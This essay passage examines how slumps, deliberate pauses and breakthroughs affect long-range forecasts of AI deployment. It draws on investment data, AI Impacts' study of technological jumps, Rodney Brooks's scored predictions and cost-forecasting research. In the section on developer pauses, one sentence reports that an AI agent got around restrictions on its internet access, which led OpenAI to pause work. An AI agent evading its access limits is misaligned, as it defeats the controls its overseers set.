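Fakti.bg's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* cites Axios figures of up to $7 trillion in industry-wide infrastructure investment by 2030 and up to $3.6 trillion in revenue from it. The gap makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is, because equipment bought in 2029 will still earn money after 2030.

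Demand for computing remains strong. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year and Amazon's rose 39%. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts have trimmed their forecasts of AI spending, while companies that rent out chips describe customers queuing for years. But some of those customers are AI laboratories spending investors' money. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so their cloud sales are not independent evidence that end users will pay enough.

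### What could start a slump

Share prices were already falling in November. On the 25th, the Nasdaq-100 index of large technology companies was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chipmakers was 43% below its June peak. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* attributes the fall to debt-funded construction, inflation, proposed tariffs, and election results that made stricter AI regulation more likely.

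None of this is yet an investment slump. AI shares had fallen several times earlier in 2026 and recovered, once within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). After reporting their third-quarter results, the four large companies still planned to spend another $232 billion by year-end. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in November but were 45% above it by early December.

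Credit is a more direct route from falling markets to falling investment. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, had bonds yielding almost 18% in late November. If a chip loses 30% of its value in a year, an owner who borrows at 6% needs it to earn 36% of its price that year after paying for electricity and staff, while one who borrows at 18% needs 48%. Projects that were profitable at the lower rate may no longer be worth starting. Stronger companies face higher costs too. Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports record prices for insurance against default by Alphabet and Oracle.

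A large customer's failure could have the same effect. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI for much of their business, so if OpenAI bought less computing power than it has promised, their revenue would fall and lenders might become more cautious with everyone. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make the industry's opaque debts even harder to assess, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*.

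Investment can also fall short even when money and customers are available. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Higher interest rates and electricity shortages have slowed construction elsewhere.

Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) proposes six indicators to watch: investment, construction times, adoption, prices, competition and public trust. At the end of 2026 the signs are mixed. Investment and cloud sales are rising quickly, but voters have become more hostile to data centres, and the release of a cheaper Chinese model, Kimi K3, triggered a sell-off in July. A forecaster could reasonably put the annual chance of a slump over the next few years above the 3% that the AI winters suggest, but can't tell from this evidence when one would start.

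### Pauses by developers and limits from governments

Progress can also slow by deliberate choice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused other work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

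These pauses were too short to matter much to a ten-year forecast. In the earlier example, adoption is growing by about three percentage points a year when it reaches 64%. Even if a two-week pause in training stopped all adoption for two weeks, the forecast would fall by only about a tenth of a point. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-6.2, by the end of November.

A slowdown across the whole industry would matter more, but a company has little reason to start one alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its development unless its rivals do too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to slow down but considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", according to *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

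Governments could impose a stall without the companies' agreement. Data centres were a major issue in the November elections, many places held votes on restricting them, and lawmakers in Washington and many states are drafting AI rules. Limits on construction would first lower forecasts of data-centre capacity, while rules on training would slow improvements in capabilities but leave existing models in use.

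Stalls of this kind are more likely after a large gain in capability, because developers sometimes hold back systems they consider dangerous, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A forecaster who treats the two events as unrelated will underestimate how often a stall follows a breakthrough.

### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to judge how likely they are in AI. It began with about ninety suggestions, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, later updated) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

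The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

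They found 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), and these came from only ten events. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Each trend averaged 0.001 such jumps a year, or a 1% chance of a jump in ten years. If AI deployment depended on 15 unrelated capabilities, each with that 1% chance, the chance of at least one jump would be 14%. But AI capabilities tend to improve together, so the number of independent ones is probably smaller.

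The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their result as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%, compared with the 32% AI Impacts found.

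The same test is too strict for AI, however, because measuring jumps in years makes them look much rarer in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or more than a hundred-thousandfold. The earlier example of a breakthrough, a sixteenfold gain in fourteen months, would put AI only fourteen months ahead of schedule, far short of the ten years required for even a moderate jump.

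In AI, too, a system can change the direction of a field without registering as a jump. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current AI boom, although it had only two earlier years of data for comparison.

Some of the largest technological jumps led to little use. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, and no one built a larger ship for about forty years. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for only about a month, and it took eight years to get a second one working.

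Gradual progress can also produce a sudden jump in use when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly far enough. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace suggests people watching the trends could have predicted some jumps like this. For AI, the threshold might be the reliability at which a firm no longer has to check every result.

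### Combining the scenarios

The next example uses the earlier adoption curve, which reaches 64% after ten years if the trend continues unbroken, 53% if adoption halts for three years, and 77% if a breakthrough comes in year three. The probabilities are illustrative. A breakthrough gets 15%, close to the 14% that economists gave to rapid AI progress. A stall gets 20%, which covers only a stall severe enough to stop adoption for three years. That is much less likely than a slump of any kind.

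Mean = 0.20 × 53 + 0.65 × 64 + 0.15 × 77 = 63.75%

The result is almost exactly the trend forecast. A stall lowers the mean by 0.20 × 11, or 2.2 points, and a breakthrough raises it by 0.15 × 13, or about 2 points, so the two nearly cancel. The spread does not cancel, because variance counts squared distances from the mean:

Variance between scenarios = 0.20 × 10.75² + 0.65 × 0.25² + 0.15 × 13.25² ≈ 49.5

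The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 7 points. Suppose that uncertainty about prices, regulation, the adoption ceiling and everything else adds a standard deviation of 12 points within each scenario. That is a variance of 144, which brings the total variance to 193.5. The shocks account for 49.5 of that total, or about 26%, and raise the overall standard deviation from 12 to only 13.9 points.

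Other assumptions change the spread much more than the mean.

| Assumption | Mean | Standard deviation between scenarios | Shocks' share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 63.8% | 7.0 points | 26% |
| Both shocks are twice as likely | 63.5% | 9.9 points | 41% |
| The breakthrough also raises the ceiling from 80% to 95% | 65.7% | 11.1 points | 46% |
| A three-year halt follows the breakthrough | 62.3% | 4.7 points | 14% |

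Doubling both probabilities barely changes the mean, even though it makes a shock of some kind more likely than not. A forecaster could therefore call the mean robust, but anyone who relied on it alone would face a 40% chance of the stall level of 53%.

If the breakthrough raises the ceiling on adoption by bringing in people who previously had no use for AI, adoption in that scenario reaches 90% instead of 77%. The mean rises by only two points because the scenario is unlikely, but the shocks then account for nearly half of the variance. The upper end of the forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a breakthrough would bring these people in.

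In the last row, adoption speeds up after year three, investors build too much, and a slump stops adoption from year five to year eight. Adoption then reaches 67%, only slightly above the trend. The spread narrows because the gains and losses cancel within a single future instead of between different ones. The original example leaves out this sequence because it allows only one shock in each scenario.

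Opposite shocks may not cancel out for other measures. For the technology that starts at 0.1% adoption, the earlier curve gives 0.6% after a halt, 1.2% on trend and 6.5% after a breakthrough. With the original probabilities, the mean is about 1.9%, more than 50% above the trend forecast. Someone forecasting driverless taxis would therefore need a good estimate of the chance of a breakthrough, even if they could forecast office software without one.

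Uncertainty about the probabilities has less effect on the forecast for the established technology. If the chance of a breakthrough stayed at 15% and the chance of a stall ranged from 3% to 64%, the range consistent with the AI winters, the mean forecast would lie between 59% and 66%. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing in advance which observable events should prompt a reassessment. For example, a forecaster could decide to raise the chance of a stall from 20% to 50% if the four large technology companies planned to spend less next year than this year. If the chance of a breakthrough didn't change, that would lower the mean forecast by about three points.

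## How have long-range forecasts survived past slumps and surprises?

We can directly test how robust forecasts are by checking old ones whose dates have passed. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a set of forecasts that are unusually easy to check, and he has reviewed them every January since. Over that period, language models have come to dominate the AI industry, and General Motors has closed Cruise, which once led the American driverless-taxi business.

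### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year. "By" a year means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, which begins just after his 95th birthday. A few predictions give a window, with both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date.

He based the dates on how much of each technology already existed. He expected faster progress where most of the parts were in mass production, as with electric cars, and very slow progress where nobody had shown a working version even in a laboratory. He then allowed time for adoption, and warned that his rules of thumb could be too optimistic. They would have led him to expect that IPv6, an addressing system that lets far more devices join the internet, would be universal by about 2010. At the end of 2017 its share ranged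 from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic.

The table gives a sample of the predictions, with outcomes from his later reviews.

| Prediction | Date | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 and planned five more for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Far off |
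| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close in San Francisco by the start of 2025, with remote human help |
| A major city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | No city had done so |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
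| A conversational agent with long-term context, in general use | 2025 | Not achieved, according to Brooks |
| A robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, use no earlier than 2028 | No convincing demonstration |

Brooks's prediction about the next big thing is his most relevant to a breakthrough. He expected it to come from research that was already published, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared in June 2017. But he did not know it would be language models, and in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He says he was lucky with the date. A forecaster who correctly predicts when a breakthrough will happen may still not know who will use it or for what.

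Language models had little effect on how Brooks's predictions about physical machines turned out. By 2026 nobody had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, and Brooks thought several of his dates for robots had been too early. Three years is a short time for one field to benefit from another, but the record doesn't support raising every deployment forecast because one kind of AI has advanced suddenly.

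#### How far to trust the scores

Brooks grades his own forecasts, and some of the grades depend on definitions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like the one he had ruled out before 2032. He does not count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, and in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no such help. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". If the definition requires only that no driver is in the car, his forecast was too pessimistic by about eight years.

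The prediction about the next big thing has a similar problem, because it specified something "beyond deep learning" and language models are deep neural networks, as Brooks explains in the same scorecard. The original post also gives 2022 as the earliest date for the first driverless-taxi service, while the later scorecards give 2021, although Brooks writes that he has never changed the predictions.

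To his credit, Brooks sometimes makes the test harder for himself. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services with remote helpers towards the 50-city total. He still scored the prediction as correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have had to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year.

A "no earlier than" claim is wrong only if the event comes early, so it still counts as correct if the event comes decades late or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, though he now calls even 2027 "probably wildly optimistic". He expects to mark his predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" for the same reason. He considered a separate colour for such cases and used it at least once. Of the 18 predictions in his original table on cars,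 only one has a "by" date.

A scorecard also omits whatever the forecaster did not think to predict. Brooks says he missed the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from a total of 46 launches to 582 in eight years. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of those launches. Deployment can grow very quickly when the builder doesn't have to persuade anyone else to buy.

### Failed forecasts of driverless cars

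By 2017 deep learning had transformed computer vision, and executives at car and technology companies concluded that driverless cars would soon follow. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions they made around that time. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and by his count none of the eighteen has come true.

The executives had products to sell and investors to impress, and Brooks doesn't explain how he chose the twenty. His strict definition also matters, since Waymo does carry passengers without a driver. But even on a looser definition, the mass use the industry promised has not arrived. Brooks's scorecard cites an August 2025 estimate that Waymo had a total of about 1,800 vehicles in its five cities.

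These forecasts went wrong in the step from capability to deployment. Cars soon became far better at recognising pedestrians and lanes, but a taxi business also needs to handle rare situations that a human driver would sort out in seconds. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

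Short-range forecasts also fail. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company's supervised taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles that year. By November he was talking instead of doubling the fleet, which had started at 30. Waymo had promised to add two cities in 2025 and did so. A company's record of meeting its targets is probably a better guide to whether it will meet the next one than the quality of its latest demonstration.

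### Brooks's predictions to 2036

In March 2025 Brooks made five more predictions, which run to 1 January 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One concerns quantum computers, and the other four concern AI and robots. Each of those four is only a sentence or two long.

**Driverless cars.** Brooks predicts that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether driverless cars in the United States "are successful or abandoned", and that profits will depend on how often people have to intervene. Success and abandonment would both fit the prediction, so a slump could hardly refute it, but a slump could greatly change the number of driverless cars on the road. Brooks thinks that if both companies failed, no rival could raise enough capital, and the idea would be set aside for many years however well the technology worked.

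Waymo and Zoox both depend on wealthy parent companies. When Brooks wrote, Waymo had annualised revenue of about $350 million and had raised $5.6 billion to expand. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, and Amazon, which owns Zoox, have since committed nearly all their spare cash to data centres. A parent company can also withdraw without a slump. General Motors suspended Cruise in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and shut it down a year later, during an AI boom.

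A breakthrough that made interventions rare would help both companies. It would prove Brooks wrong only if it also let a third company catch up, for instance by making ordinary cameras good enough to replace expensive sensors.

Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. A slump would make both forecasts more likely to hold. A breakthrough in language or reasoning would barely affect them, because he attributes the robots' limits to poor sensing, the wrong training data and the physics of heavy machines that have to balance.

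A breakthrough in the control of robot hands could refute the first claim, but "pathetic" has no agreed measure, and Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Brooks exempts new mechanical systems from the second claim, though they are the breakthrough most likely to overturn it. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots.

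Today's AI uses a very simple model of a brain cell that dates from around 1960. Brooks predicts that researchers will find several promising replacements by 2036 but no clear winner. Their main incentive is the high cost of training. A slump would make cheaper methods more attractive but leave less money to develop them, and in the short run it would make a clear winner less likely.

A breakthrough could prove this prediction wrong. The transformer was widely accepted as the next major advance about six years after its first paper. At the same pace, a new method that appeared before 2030 could be as widely accepted by 2036.

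Brooks expects useful deployments to depend on language models that can explain which data led to their answers, and on surrounding software that restricts what the models do. He also expects companies to compete to build this software. A slump would shrink the budgets for it, but firms that kept using existing models would still need it. After a breakthrough, a model that seldom made things up would need less checking, but a more capable agent might need tighter limits.

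None of the four predictions includes a number of users, firms or vehicles. All four could come true whether 2% or 50% of American taxi rides in 2036 are driverless.

### Robustness against informativeness

A forecaster can make almost any claim survive a slump or surprise by making it vaguer. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Brooks's January 2024 warning that there may be another AI winter "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, the largest technology companies were investing almost twice as much as a year before. But Brooks gave no date and said only "may", so nobody can show that he was wrong. He also cites the head of a humanoid-robot company who says that its robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That forecast is highly informative, but almost any setback would make it wrong.

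Scoring rules can put the two virtues on one scale. One common rule applies to 80% intervals:

Score = width of the interval + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses it

Lower scores are better, and both vagueness and error raise the score. The table applies the rule to the earlier adoption example, in which 53% of possible users adopt after a stall (probability 20%), 64% on trend (probability 65%) and 77% after a breakthrough (probability 15%).

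| Forecast interval | Score after a stall | Score on trend | Score after a breakthrough | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–68% | 78 | 8 | 98 | 35.5 |
| 53–77% | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 20–95% | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The narrow forecast has the best score about two times in three, but its average is worse than the middle one's because its rare misses carry large penalties. The widest forecast is never wrong but has by far the worst average. A real interval would have to be wider than 53–77%, since the example includes no uncertainty except the two shocks. A "no earlier than" prediction is an interval with no upper end, so the rule would give it an infinitely bad score. That score is fair if a planner has to decide how many charging depots to build, but harsh if the planner only needs to know what won't happen soon.

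### How well trends have predicted costs

Brooks relies on judgement. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests more systematically whether past trends in a technology's cost predict its later cost. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly figures for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they went back to a past year, fitted a trend to the six latest figures available at that point, and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

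Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks do not fade, so a bad year leaves costs higher than expected from then on. The model implies that the average squared error grows as follows:

E(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. E is in units of the technology's usual year-to-year variance. The term τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, an error that grows every year. The fraction in front accounts for estimating the variance from few data.

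The next table takes the square root of E to give a typical error, in multiples of one year's normal fluctuation.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

When the historical record is short, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is about five times that of a one-year forecast. Records of AI use are short. The earlier calculation, for example, had only two comparable figures from the Census Bureau's question on firms' use of AI.

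The observed squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that tend to persist into the following year, and a version of the model that allows for this fits well. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and with Farmer and Lafond's figures for them, this version predicts that the price after ten years will be about 37% of its starting level. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be between 18% and 76% of that level, so a fall is likely but its size is uncertain.

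#### What the test implies for a stall

The cost data include several abrupt changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but their results include the forecast errors the breaks caused. They conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Their forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Further ahead, progress was somewhat slower than the trends implied.

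This is more reassuring than it should be because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that clearly improved over the whole record, which removed many of the cases in which progress had failed. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was one of the 13 technologies they dropped. In 2018 nobody could have known which AI applications would go on to improve enough to pass such a test.

They also tested costs, which are only one influence on use. For deployment, they offered only a simple extrapolation, which suggested that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That forecast will miss badly, because solar supplied only around 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is a minor part of energy use. But they were right to doubt the experts. The International Energy Agency's scenario for high use of renewables had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity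 by 2050, a share they now look likely to reach much sooner.

Combining forecasting methods may help less than it seems to. Wright's law links falling costs to the total number of units produced, while a generalised Moore's law links them to time alone, so a slump in production should affect only forecasts based on Wright's law. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, which makes agreement between them weak evidence that either is right.

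### Why a change of trend defeats extrapolation

Economists have studied the same problem in forecasts of growth and inflation. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, identify location shifts as one main cause of forecasts that go wrong year after year. A location shift is a sudden change in the average level of a series or in the slope of its trend. Outcomes then follow a new path while the model keeps forecasting the old one, so the errors all have the same sign and do not average out.

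A model can omit important influences and still forecast tolerably as long as past relationships hold. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, conclude that using the wrong model rarely causes forecast failure by itself, whereas location shifts (changes in a series' underlying mean) do. Some other changes, such as in how long random shocks last, may also leave the average forecast unbiased. A forecaster worried about a slump should therefore spend less effort refining the adoption curve and more identifying what could change its slope.

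Some forecasting methods recover from a shift faster than others. Suppose the share of firms using AI has grown by four percentage points a year for nine years and then grows by only one. A forecaster who averages the ten years gets 3.7 points a year and predicts a rise of 37 points over the next decade, while one who uses only the latest year predicts 10. The second forecast is much better if a technical plateau has begun, but much worse if firms merely delayed their purchases for a few months.

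In Farmer and Lafond's cost data, forecasts based on longer histories had smaller errors, up to the sixteen years they examined most closely, which suggests that the trends seldom changed permanently. AI deployment may be less stable, because a few companies' budgets and a few governments' rules can alter it. The value of a long record also depends on what is being forecast. After the dot-com crash, internet traffic kept to its trend while revenue growth slowed sharply, so the long record would have been a good guide to traffic but not to revenue.

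Clements and Hendry also point out that whether a shift causes a break depends partly on the model, since a shift that the model already has a term for does not break it. Conditional forecasts use this idea. A forecaster who has worked out in advance how a stall would affect adoption has a second forecast ready, but does not know when to switch to it, and breaks are usually easier to recognise in retrospect than when they occur.

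### Benchmarks and deployment since 2022

Expert panels have recently made the opposite mistake to the car executives by underestimating progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert predicted that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

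Individuals who make public predictions have tended to err in the opposite direction. jessicata, who collects and scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, found that those about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. One forecaster expected a score of 75% by the end of that year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but the best score in her review was 37.2%. She notes that people who expect dramatic change are more likely to publish predictions about the near future, so her collection is not a fair sample of informed opinion.

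Predictions about AI use did no better. One commentator wrote that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which jessicata judged false in any meaningful sense. Anthropic, which has strong reasons to use its own product, later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's deadline.

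Two predictions for mid-2026 show AI capability running ahead of expectations and deployment falling slightly behind. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by then. METR's estimate had already reached twelve hours in February, though at a success rate of only 50%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it very likely that data centres of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational by mid-2026. In September, Epoch AI put the largest at about 946 megawatts. Wildeford was nearly right, and the delay would barely affect a ten-year forecast, but Brooks would have expected a delay.

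The forecasts in these cases were made by people other than the expert panels, so they do not establish that the panels overestimate deployment. The panels' main forecasts of AI use are for dates that have not yet arrived. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast of AI-assisted working hours is for 2030.

If the panels have underestimated capability, that alone may make their deployment forecasts too low. The economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave rapid progress a 14% probability and expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 if it happened. If they would expect 9% otherwise, and both figures are treated as averages, their overall forecast is about 11%. Raising the probability of rapid progress to 50% lifts the forecast to 16.5%, an increase of about half. This correction assumes that the economists were right about how quickly firms would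 respond to better AI, which is the step the car executives got wrong.
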